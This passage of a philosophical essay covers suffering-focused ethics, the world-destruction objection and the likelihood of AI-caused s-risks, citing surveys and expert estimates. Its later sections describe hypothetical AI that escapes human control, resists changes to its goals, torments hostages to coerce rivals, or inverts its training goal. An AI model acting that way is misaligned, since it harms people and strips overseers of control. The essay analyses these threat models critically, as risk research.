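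The ratios can't be read as exchange rates between happiness and suffering. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, the average answer was a world with about 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100. Welfare in that world adds up to −17,180, so participants gave suffering far less weight than a plain sum does. They presumably knew that the suffering was worse than the mild happiness was good, but they didn't adjust their answers by anything like a factor of a hundred.

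The experiments offer no support for the Asymmetry. Participants judged that adding one person at +100 to a world of a million neutral people improved it about as much as adding one at −100 worsened it (by 1.06 and 0.92 points on a seven-point scale). The same was true in a follow-up that started with an empty world. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of people thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, was relevant to a couple's decision whether to have the child.

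A different experiment seems more favourable to suffering-focused views. In it, 789 people chose between civilisations of different sizes. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the civilisations were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller one, and the preference grew stronger with size. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes that truly representative governments would care more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones.

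But participants also became less keen on large civilisations when the inhabitants' lives were neutral, so a dislike of crowds probably explains part of the pattern. Compared with the neutral ratings, happiness raised the rating for the larger civilisation in the smallest pair by about 0.5 points, and unhappiness lowered it by 1.6. In the largest pair, happiness raised it by 0.2 and unhappiness lowered it by 1.2. Unhappiness mattered more at every size, but the aversion to it didn't grow with size.

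Some of the participants' answers are hard to defend on any theory. On average, they thought a world of 1,000 people at −100 would be better with another 1,000 people at −90, presumably because this improves the average. But when the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad. Intuitions this unstable can't show how much happiness makes up for torment, but they can show that a view isn't obvious to everyone. Neutrality about creating happy people isn't, and neither is the idea that no amount of happiness could make up for torture, since the average participant accepted a world in which a quarter of the people felt tortured.

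People demand much more happiness in return for suffering when they would cause the suffering themselves. In a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need for them to push a button to create it, and the median was 100 for each person who suffered. In a smaller pilot by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman in 2001, all 14 participants refused to give one person a minute of intense pain so that ten others could each have a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of others would be enough. These results fit Mogensen's explanation of Omelas, that people object more to what someone does to the victim than to the resulting world, although differences in wording may also explain part of the gap.

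## Whether the view makes extinction the better outcome

If no amount of happiness can make up for one life of torture, as Mogensen's premises imply, a future that contains even one such life is worse than no future. If humanity survives for long, someone will very likely live such a life, so the best outcome would seem to be a painless end to all life today. Critics have raised this objection to suffering-focused ethics since the 1950s.

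### The ruler with a painless weapon

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) gave this principle its name and its best-known objection. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly kill every human being. Without it, people would certainly suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, so a ruler whose only duty was to minimise suffering would have to use it. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked. He added that, on the same principle, even a slightly painful murder usually benefits the victim, because being stabbed hurts less than all the toothache and illness the victim would otherwise suffer.

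Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* reports that Popper accepted the logic but said he had only meant a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Ord adds that he knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported negative utilitarianism. But the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius believed that goods cannot outweigh certain evils, which Ord would count as a version of negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) notes that Hedenius published much the same objection to his own view in 1955.

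### Which views the objection hits

Suppose the rest of history would contain 1,000 units of happiness, 50 of ordinary suffering and 1 of extreme suffering, while a painless extinction would contain none of these.

| View | Value of survival, with extinction at zero | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering counts | 51 units of suffering | Extinction |
| Any suffering, however mild, outweighs all happiness | 51 units of suffering | Extinction |
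| Lexical priority for extreme suffering | 1 unit of extreme suffering | Extinction |
| Extreme suffering counts ten times | 1,000 − 50 − 10 = 940 | Survival |
| Plain sum | 1,000 − 50 − 1 = 949 | Survival |

The objection therefore doesn't apply to moderate extra weight, at least if the future contains much more happiness than suffering. With a weight above 950, extinction would be the better outcome in this example. If suffering exceeded happiness, extinction would be better even without extra weight. A version of the objection also applies to people who think that new happy lives add nothing, although they can still count what people already alive would lose.

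Ord also criticises the strictest views with examples that involve no killing. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy where someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. If any suffering outweighs all happiness, it would be right to prevent that pinprick by reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes. And if happiness counts for nothing, losing nearly all that joy wouldn't matter even if it prevented no pinprick. So these views have a problem with how they rank outcomes, apart from what they allow people to do.

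Giving suffering extra weight faces a different objection. Ord imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit is a fixed contribution to a person's well-being. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so it counts as morally bad even though it benefits everyone. This is a good argument against giving extra weight to every discomfort. Giving the weight only to people whose lives are bad as a whole can avoid the objection, since each person in the example ends up 5 units better off. Restricting the weight to extreme suffering helps less, because people sometimes have good reason to accept agony, such as that of a painful operation.

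### Killing, dying and having no children

Smart's example combines several things people might object to. In a second version, an unnoticed asteroid kills everyone painlessly. In a third, everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last generation lives long, contented lives.

For someone who cares only about suffering, the third ending is the worst, since people go on having headaches until they die. Most people would probably rank the endings the other way round. The ruler murders billions, the asteroid kills people who wanted to go on living, and the childless generation loses much less. Some would still find the third ending very sad, because nobody would be left to enjoy or add to what humanity has made. But much of the horror of Smart's example comes from the murder and from what the victims lose. Someone can object to both and still believe that nothing is lost if later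 generations never exist.

### Whether the damned would be better off not existing

Theologians asked a narrower question, about individual sufferers. Augustine claimed in *The City of God* that wretched people, if offered a choice between endless misery and immediate annihilation, would joyfully choose to go on existing. He cited poor and destitute people who fear death and try to delay it, animals that flee from it, and even plants that root themselves in the earth. These examples are weak evidence about torment, because plants have no preferences and being poor is very different from being in agony. Cluster headaches drive more than half of patients to consider suicide, which is better evidence and suggests the opposite of what Augustine claimed.

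The Supplement to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, which followers compiled from his earlier work after he died, also disagrees with Augustine. Its article *Whether the damned by right and deliberate reason would wish not to be* accepts that non-existence is never desirable in itself, because it contains nothing good, but argues that it can be desirable as a relief, since "to lack an evil is a kind of good". In this sense, non-existence is better for the damned than misery, and they can rationally prefer it.

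On this account, ceasing to exist is better for a person only because it ends their misery, so it does not benefit someone who isn't miserable.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some annihilationists think God ends the existence of the damned as a punishment, perhaps after a period of suffering, and others think he does it out of love. Annihilation is milder than endless torment, but it could be harsher than a hell in which people are unhappy but would rather stay.

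Even if annihilation would be better for the damned, God might not be free to cause it. The philosopher Eleonore Stump reads Aquinas as holding that God must never destroy a being unless this produces more being or goodness overall. An outcome can therefore be better for a victim even if no one has the right to cause it.

God could also annihilate the damned without harming anyone in heaven, whereas Smart's weapon kills the happy along with the miserable. If torment is worse than non-existence, that is a reason to free the victims or, if that is impossible, to let them die. It is a reason for extinction only if nobody can help the victims separately and other people's happiness can't make up for their suffering.

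### Himma's argument against having children

Kenneth Himma argued in 2010 that belief in hell, or infernalism, makes it wrong to have children. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* reconstructs his argument and the dispute that followed. Himma combined infernalism with the belief that only people of the right faith are saved and with what he called the New Life Principle. In its later wording, the principle forbids having a child if the would-be parents rationally believe the child is likely enough to suffer severe harm for as long as it lives. Himma imagined God announcing that any child a couple conceives in the next two weeks will be kidnapped, tortured for three weeks and killed, and he argued that the couple should surely wait.

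Shaun Bawulski replied in 2013 that God also takes part in creating each person. The principle would then forbid God to create anyone who will be damned, so everyone would have to be saved. Himma answered that God may be subject to different moral principles, or to principles that humans don't understand. Bawulski also doubted that the risk was high enough, since parents strongly influence what their children believe. And he thought the principle forbade far too much, because poverty, depression and chronic migraine can cause lasting harm too.

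*Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* replaces the probability in Himma's principle with *maximin*, a rule that tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It gives these illustrative values:

| | If the child would go to hell | If the child would go to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Don't have a child | −10 | −10 |

The worst result of having a child is −1,000 and the worst result of not having one is −10, so maximin forbids having children. Expected value permits it if the chance of hell is below 50.5%, so for parents who think their child will probably be saved, the argument depends on maximin.

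*Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* uses three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls to defend applying maximin to this choice. The probabilities must be unknown or very uncertain, the alternative must have a terrible possible outcome, and the person choosing must care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees. Parents who believe in heaven don't meet the last condition. The paper answers that hell is far worse than anything that could result from staying childless, but this only repeats the condition about terrible outcomes.

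The new version avoids Bawulski's complaint about poverty and illness, because no earthly harm lasts as long as an immortal soul. Someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife can't use this defence, because severe pain can last a whole life. For them, the revised principle might forbid having children even if there is no hell.

A follower of Aquinas might object that existing in hell is better than not existing, because existence is itself good. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* replies that anyone who makes this objection has to say it would be irrational to choose immediate annihilation over eternal torment at the Last Judgment. The Supplement to the *Summa* supports this reply, since it says the damned can rationally prefer not to exist.

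### From one child to a large future

The argument from s-risks against a large future has a similar structure:

| Step | Having a child | A large future |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Whether to create a person | Whether to let trillions of people or conscious programs come to exist |
| The danger | The child goes to hell | Some of them live in torment |
| Why the benefits don't settle it | The worst outcome matters more than the chance of heaven | Happiness in other lives can't make up for torment |
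| The conclusion | Don't have children | Don't create a large future |

The two arguments give different reasons why the benefits aren't enough. A child goes either to heaven or to hell, so the parents are gambling with a single life. A large future would almost certainly contain both happy lives and tormented ones. If ten trillion people each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment, about ten of them would be tormented, and the chance that at least one would be is 99.995%. An opponent of a large future therefore needs only the disputed claim that happiness in some lives can't make up for torment in others, and doesn't have to assume maximin.

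Maximin would be a bad rule for people who work on s-risks. Cutting the chance of a torment future from one in ten to one in a billion leaves the worst possible outcome unchanged, so by this rule the work would achieve nothing.

Neither argument supports killing anyone. A couple can stay childless, and someone who fears a large future can oppose settling space or building conscious software while the eight billion people now alive carry on. Believers in hell can also easily avoid the conclusion by giving up the belief. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* presents its argument as a dilemma of this kind and doesn't tell anyone to stop having children. Changing one's beliefs can't remove the risks from AI, but people may be able to reduce them.

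### Utilitarians who would replace everyone

Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarians cannot fairly raise Smart's objection, because their theory can also require killing everyone. Suppose the beings now on Earth would have 120 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, a net total of 100. Someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with beings who would have 300 units of happiness and 150 of suffering, a net total of 150. An ordinary utilitarian would have to approve, while a negative utilitarian would have to refuse because suffering would increase by 130 units. Ordinary utilitarianism would even require destroying a paradise with no suffering to replace it with a slightly happier one.

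Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent suffering is easier to defend than killing to create more happiness. He compares killing to prevent suffering to putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to commit murder. These comparisons are weak because the animal's death ends its own pain and the would-be murderer threatens others, while most of the ruler's victims are neither in agony nor dangerous.

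Knutsson also denies that there is any positive well-being to lose. He reports never noticing an experience of his own that was better than neutral, and says that even his major accomplishments mainly brought relief. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and doesn't know what more either side could say. Many people would find it easier to believe that they have been happy than that they would have lost nothing by dying painlessly.

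His argument about replacement is more successful. It means ordinary utilitarians need another reason to prefer their own theory, though it doesn't make negative utilitarianism any easier to believe. Someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong in either case has a reason to reject both theories.

This charge against ordinary utilitarians now comes up in arguments about AI companies. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns that many people who work on AI want to maximise total well-being. If conscious AI systems could get more pleasure than humans from each watt of power, giving them all the resources would maximise the total. The essay discusses a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such systems receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. It concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names want human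 extinction, but raises the concern that they would accept some risk of it for the sake of a happier universe.

It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be "morally superior" to people. This is one person's estimate, and "morally superior" needn't mean "happier". The essay is good evidence that total utilitarians face the same charge as negative utilitarians, but poor evidence of how many would act on such a view. It proposes caring more about those to whom one is closer. That view doesn't favor replacing humanity, but it would also give less weight to the torment of distant strangers or unfamiliar machines.

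### What rights and practical reasons can answer

Someone can believe that an empty world would be better and still think it wrong to kill people to get one. Smart considered this position when he discussed Popper's principle against tyranny. He thought that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, an objection that doesn't apply to destroying the world, since nobody would be left to suffer. His argument is a good reply to people who justify rights by their consequences. It doesn't affect those who think that everyone has a right to life that doesn't depend on its consequences, but they are no longer utilitarians, because they believe that the act with the best consequences can be wrong.

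Some utilitarians reply that people should develop habits and feelings that would stop them from ever committing mass murder. Knutsson rejects this defence because the killing would still be right in theory if it had the best results, and because it might be best for a few powerful people, such as presidents, to have different habits.

Even someone who wants only to reduce suffering has strong practical reasons to reject violence. Knutsson points out that without humans, more wild animals might suffer, with nobody to help them. Another intelligent species could evolve later and spread into space. An AI that killed everyone might also spread through space and create vastly more beings that suffer, so a negative utilitarian has good reason to fear an AI takeover. People with unusual values also achieve more by compromising with others, and a failed attack would cause suffering and turn the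 public against them. Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because nobody could reverse extinction if lexical priority turned out to be wrong.

Together these points make it very unlikely that a careful negative utilitarian would try to end the world. But they don't answer the theoretical objection, because Smart's ruler has a weapon that is certain to work and has no harmful side effects. If the ruler would be wrong to use it, then it can't be true both that only suffering matters and that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. The same goes for lexical priority combined with that claim about right acts.

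A defender of lexical priority can drop that claim and accept a right not to be killed. That right forbids what the ruler does, but an engineer who could deflect the asteroid and lets it hit doesn't kill anyone in the sense that the right forbids. If the future would contain any extreme suffering, lexical priority also implies that the painless impact is the better outcome. To explain why the engineer should deflect the asteroid, the defender needs a duty to rescue people that applies even when rescuing them leads to a worse outcome.

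Preventing AI from killing everyone is more like deflecting the asteroid than refusing to use the weapon. Knutsson holds that people should generally support measures against extinction only if those measures don't increase the risk of severe suffering, so the issue affects practical decisions. Someone who gives extreme suffering ten times the usual weight can want humanity to survive, as long as they expect the future to contain much more happiness than suffering. They can still work on s-risks if they think their effort would do more good there.

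## How likely AI is to cause extreme suffering on a vast scale

No AI system has caused suffering on anything like the scale of an s-risk, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. Researchers describe how it might happen and estimate how likely each step is. If a scenario needs four steps, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole scenario is about 6%. If each step has a 10% chance, the probability is one in 10,000. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree greatly about the overall probability.

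DiGiovanni divides s-risks into three kinds. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing something else, agential s-risks are ones someone brings about on purpose, and natural s-risks include the suffering of wild animals on other planets. AI wouldn't cause natural suffering, but it might help relieve it.

### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming, which causes suffering to save money, is the closest precedent. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion in 2020. AI could repeat this pattern if someone ran vast numbers of minds that could suffer, if preventing their suffering required some sacrifice, and if whoever was in charge cared too little to make it.

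The minds might be conscious programs used as workers. A civilisation spread across many stars would need an immense amount of computing, and such programs might do some of it for owners who gave them no more thought than slaveholders gave slaves. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the suffering would be hard to prevent. Pain is useful to animals because it makes them avoid damage, but a designer might get the same behaviour from a program that feels nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if painless minds are easy to build, but finds it unclear whether they are.

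Suffering minds might also exist inside simulations. A civilisation that wanted to predict how aliens would behave could simulate the evolution of life on many planets, in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel hunger and fear. Relieving their suffering would take effort and might make the simulation less accurate. But it is doubtful that the predictions would need this much detail. Meteorologists predict storms without simulating every molecule, and a civilisation that only wanted to know how aliens negotiate could leave out most of what happens in an animal's brain.

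Spreading wildlife through space could cause vast suffering even if software can't be conscious. People who value wild nature might seed other planets with life, and the animals that evolved there would starve, fall ill and eat each other as animals do on Earth. Few people doubt that many animals can suffer, so the most doubtful part of this scenario is whether anyone would have enough motive to do it. DiGiovanni considers the incentive to create biological life in space relatively weak. People who want wilderness but not the suffering in it might also accept a version with less suffering.

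Scenarios in which AI causes suffering as a by-product are more plausible than those that require cruelty, because they require only indifference, which is common. But most of them depend on software that can suffer.

### Whether software could suffer

Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular biological structures. Others think that what a system is made of doesn't matter, so a computer could be conscious if it worked in the right way. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues lean towards the second view, but judge that the AI systems of the time were probably not conscious.

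No reliable test can show whether an AI can suffer. Doctors judge a patient's pain partly by what the patient says, but a chatbot trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Scientists also disagree about what makes a brain conscious, so they don't know what to look for in a computer.

Even a conscious program might not suffer. Fernandez and colleagues distinguish consciousness, the capacity for any experience, such as seeing red, from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A program that can have only mild bad experiences would be sentient but incapable of extreme suffering. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that software can be conscious, and a 30% chance that conscious software could be in agony, should put the chance that software could be in agony at 9%.

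What people believe about AI matters as well as what is true of it:

| | AI is conscious | AI isn't conscious |
|---|---|---|
| People think it is | AI gets the moral concern it deserves | People protect machines at the expense of humans and animals |
| People think it isn't | AI may suffer without anyone noticing | People rightly treat AI as a tool |

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the worst mistake would be to think that conscious AI isn't conscious, and the next worst would be to think that unconscious AI is. They rank the mistakes by how bad they would be, not by how likely they are. Avoiding both mistakes wouldn't be enough to prevent suffering on a vast scale, since factory farms still exist even though most people know that pigs feel pain.

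### Deliberate cruelty

AI could be used for deliberate torment on a vast scale only if someone who wanted that gained control of a very powerful system, the system obeyed, and nobody else could stop it.

DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others tend to occur together, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually eager for power and good at gaining it. David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, worry more about ideological fanatics, who combine absolute certainty with hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means. By their rough classification, fanatics caused 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800. This is good evidence that fanatics can take power and kill on a huge scale, but weaker evidence that they would torment people on that scale, because someone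 who wants his enemies dead may have no wish to keep them alive.

Making AI do what its user intends wouldn't prevent extreme suffering if the user were someone like Stalin, because it would give him a more reliable tool. The least likely step in this scenario is gaining control, since someone who wanted to cause such suffering would have to prevail over companies, governments and rivals who mostly want other things, and then stay in power.

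An AI could also cause torment that no human wanted. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would probably have no interest in causing it. But suffering is central to the goals of an AI trained to reduce it, and a small error could make that AI increase it instead. DiGiovanni calls this a "near miss" and gives a harmless example from 2019, when a bug at OpenAI trained a language model to produce the kind of text that people rated worst. For a near miss to cause an s-risk, the training has to succeed in almost every respect but reverse the goal. The developers also have to overlook the error until the AI is too powerful to correct, although a system that does the opposite of what they wanted should be easy to notice.

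Training might also reward spite, as evolution seems to have done in humans, or an AI might pick up vengefulness from human writing. A developer would be less likely to notice these traits, because an AI could be helpful for years before anyone gave it a reason for revenge.

### The survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues wanted to know how many people would support endless torment as a punishment. They surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of 1,084 of them. These people had passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and given a plausible age. The survey also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain for ever, and the researchers excluded as inconsistent anyone whose two answers added up to more than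 110%.

Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that, if there were no hell, "we should create it" so that every evil person would suffer terribly and without end. Another was that the world should have a system that inflicts unbearable pain forever on people who deserve it. The last was that they would personally create such a system if they could.

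People often agree with a statement without thinking it through, so the main results count only respondents who met three conditions. They agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" from eleven durations when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
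|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't explain the whole pattern, because most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Across the whole sample, more than half of participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or more. People who wanted to create hell also scored somewhat higher on a test of sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

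The strict measure gives much lower figures. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% agreed and chose "Forever", and only 10.5% did both and said that at least 1% of people deserve it. Some of the others may have thought of hell as a deterrent or just a way to express disapproval of evil.

### The dispute over careless answers

One reader found a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think that at least 58% of all people deserve endless unbearable pain. The reader found this implausible and concluded that many people must have answered at random. The researchers replied that the table covered 2,980 participants, including those who had failed the checks. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese participants put the share at 10% or more. The reader answered that such a large drop suggests Chinese participants were less careful on average, so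 even their filtered answers may be less reliable than the American and British ones.

The researchers also pointed out that random answers would rarely meet the strict measure. Someone who clicks at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and a 99% chance of naming a share of at least 1%. The chance of doing all three is about 4%, compared with the 11–25% who did so for the statement about hell.

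The researchers report that the strict results stayed much the same when they put everyone back in, but this doesn't show that participants meant their answers. The filters removed about two thirds of participants, and if those people had answered at random, putting them back should have cut a rate of 12% to about 7%. The rate hardly changed, which suggests that many of them weren't clicking at random. They may have meant what they said, or they may have had a habit of agreeing and choosing the most extreme option, which would satisfy the strict measure every time. Some people with this habit would have failed the consistency check, which excluded anyone who said both that 100% of people deserve happiness and that 100% deserve torment.

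The comparison between countries is the weakest part of the survey. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed all the checks, and translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. The researchers also recruited their main American and British samples through a different company from the others, and none of the samples is nationally representative. The survey is therefore better evidence that a sizeable minority of people say they want endless punishment than that this minority is larger in China than in the United States.

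### From a motive to an outcome

The survey shows that the wish to punish people forever isn't confined to a few sadists, but not how many of those people would act on it. Answering an abstract question takes almost no effort, while building a place of torment takes years of work, during which people hear the victims, meet opposition and have time to change their minds. But Althaus and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful AI might make carrying out a wish as easy as answering a survey question, which is a good reason not to rely on these obstacles.

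The survey supplies only one of the numbers that an estimate needs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one person gains lasting control of the most powerful AI and a 12% chance that this person says they want endless punishment. Suppose such a person has a 10% chance of going through with it and a 50% chance that nobody stops them. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. The 12% comes from the survey, and using it here assumes that people who seize power are like people who fill in questionnaires for money. If people who seize power are three times as likely to want such punishment, the chance rises to about 1 in 560.

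Althaus and colleagues worry that a religious fanatic might try to build a hell to make scripture come true, or that a sycophantic AI might do so for him. They know of no serious theologian who has recommended this, and most believers would regard it as blasphemy because they think judgment belongs to God.

### Threats and conflict between powerful agents

A powerful AI with no interest in suffering might still threaten to torment conscious beings to get something from a rival that cares about them, such as another AI or a government. A kidnapper can likewise threaten a child without enjoying cruelty, because he knows the parents care. For such threats to cause extreme suffering on a vast scale, at least two agents must have enough power to hurt each other, one must make a threat, bargaining must fail, and that agent must then carry out the threat.

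Carrying out the threat seems to be the least likely step. Tormenting hostages after a threat has failed uses up resources and gains nothing directly, and both sides would have preferred a deal. Nuclear-armed states have threatened each other with mass death for more than seventy years without following through, which suggests that even very serious threats can go a long time without being carried out.

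Wars still happen even though both sides would usually have preferred a deal. Althaus and colleagues discuss five explanations and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them: overconfidence, refusal to compromise over sacred things, leaders who don't bear the costs, and an inability to trust the other side's promises. ISIS, for example, had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it went to war against a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its military. They don't think fanaticism does much to worsen the fifth, which is that each side hides its strength and bluffs.

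A very capable AI might be less prone to overconfidence than ISIS was, but intelligence alone doesn't make promises trustworthy when nobody can enforce them. An AI might also carry out one threat so that others would believe the next. So DiGiovanni has good reason to expect some causes of human wars to apply to AI systems too. It's less clear that conflicts between AIs would involve torment, since destroying a rival's computers might hurt the rival just as much. Torment is a useful threat only against someone who cares about suffering, so greater concern for the victims could make them more attractive as hostages.

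### Permanent entrenchment

Any of these causes would do far more harm if nobody could stop the suffering once it had begun. Under the most totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Popular protest didn't overthrow any of these regimes. AI could prevent a regime from ending through either the ruler's death or invasion. Life extension, or a copy of the ruler's mind in a computer, might keep a ruler in power indefinitely, and new defensive weapons might make invasion hopeless. Automated surveillance would make protest even harder than it was under those regimes.

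An AI with fixed goals might also protect them without a dictator's help. It would usually reject a proposal to change its goals, because it would judge the proposal by the goals it already had. If humans or AI systems settled distant stars before agreeing on how to treat conscious beings, the distances would make a later agreement hard to reach or enforce. Althaus and colleagues add that a cruel regime could cause astronomical suffering even if it controlled only 1% of the reachable universe.

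The scenario requires people with bad values to hold power when AI makes those values permanent. Something must also produce the suffering, because a government that neglects suffering does little harm if there is none. Permanence is the most doubtful of these conditions, since no government or ideology has achieved it. Values have also improved in some ways, as people have extended moral concern to more groups, and they may come to do the same for animals and software. The timing therefore matters, because values fixed today might include acceptance of factory farming, just as values fixed in 1800 would have included acceptance of slavery.

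Indifferent rulers would also be easier to bargain with than cruel ones. Someone who tolerates suffering because preventing it takes resources may agree to end it in return for a small payment, whereas a fanatic who thinks the victims deserve it may refuse any offer.

### Why an AI would keep anyone alive to suffer

The sceptical case is that an AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing a goal unrelated to people, such as solving as many equations as possible, has little reason to torment anyone. Prisoners need food, space and guarding, and the AI could use those resources for computing. It might kill people because they are in the way or might switch it off, but neither reason requires them to suffer for long. DiGiovanni accepts that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future around aims other than causing suffering.

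This argument is convincing for human victims of an AI that has no rivals and no human master. It doesn't cover an AI that uses conscious programs to solve its equations, one that keeps hostages because it still has rivals, or one that faithfully serves a cruel ruler, who supplies the motive the AI lacks. An AI catastrophe could involve suffering on a vast scale in any of these cases, but each requires further conditions, so they don't make such suffering as likely as extinction.

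Nobody has shown that machines can suffer, as sceptics also point out, but nobody has shown that they can't, and a lack of proof doesn't make it improbable. Human suffering alone might reach a vast scale. If eight billion people were tormented for a thousand years, they would endure eight trillion years of torment in total, which is probably more than all the years that humans have lived so far. That total would seem less vast compared with the suffering of all the animals in the Earth's history.

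Together, the two doubts apply to most scenarios. If the victims are human, the AI or its owner needs a reason to keep them alive, and if they are programs, software must be able to suffer. One exception is the spread of wildlife or farming to other planets, which people might want for ordinary reasons and which involves animals that can certainly suffer.

### How experts rank the danger

Specialists in AI risk disagree about machine suffering as much as philosophers do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from September to November 2025 about 24 risks, including risks to the welfare of AI systems. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

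Experts gave AI welfare low ratings, but the severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems. It covered deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and other harms to people and their surroundings. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the human rights category, which many found difficult. The researchers therefore left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

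The experts' written comments are more informative. One expert was almost certain that the danger amounts to nothing and put the chance of AI that can suffer at about one in a million, but wrote that if it did happen, the suffering could be "many orders of magnitude worse" than all factory farming to date. Together, these judgments again raise the problem of tiny chances and enormous stakes. Another expert thought that present designs very probably have no welfare to harm, but that people might well make catastrophic decisions about AI rights in the 2030s. A third listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most worrying AI risks.

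The study also covered some preconditions for s-risks. Without new safeguards, the experts gave an 18% chance that AI would concentrate power with catastrophic results by late 2030, and a 17% chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states. With practical safeguards, the figures fell to 11% and 7%. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these aren't probabilities of an s-risk. But they suggest that many experts take seriously the risk of AI giving a few people dangerous amounts of power, which is one of the less speculative steps in the scenarios about cruelty and entrenchment.

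### Published estimates

In a 2011 interview, quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction or suffering. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". His answer is one of the oldest on record, and later ones are hardly more precise:

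| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Brian Tomasik | About 70% that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced |
| 2011 | Shane Legg | Prolonged suffering caused by AI is "quite unlikely" |
| 2017 | Max Daniel | S-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI |
| 2017 | A participant on LessWrong | S-risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction |
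| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction |
| 2023 or later | DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction |
| 2025 | An expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues | About one in a million that people develop AI that can suffer by 2030 |

None of these figures is a direct estimate of the probability of an s-risk. Tomasik's 70% is conditional on space colonisation and could be right even if most of the colonists were happy. The one-in-a-million figure concerns only whether AI can suffer, and covers only five years. The LessWrong participant gave a ratio, which must be combined with an estimate for extinction to give a probability. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the low end of Legg's range for extinction and suffering together, the ratio implies a 1 in 2,000 chance of an s-risk.

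Some researchers refuse to give numbers because there are no past cases to check them against and the outcome may depend on events nobody can foresee. The Center for Reducing Suffering doesn't think a precise figure is possible. Any single number is also harder to interpret because "s-risk" has two meanings. These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 0.3%, but rough comparisons are still possible, and anyone deciding how to spend money on AI risks has to make them.

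Estimates from specialists may also be too high. People who think s-risks are negligible seldom spend years studying them, so those who publish on them aren't a neutral sample. Saeri and colleagues note that experts on a danger often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. It is therefore significant that DiGiovanni, writing for an organisation devoted to s-risks, still considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction.

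## How a moral weight changes priorities in AI work

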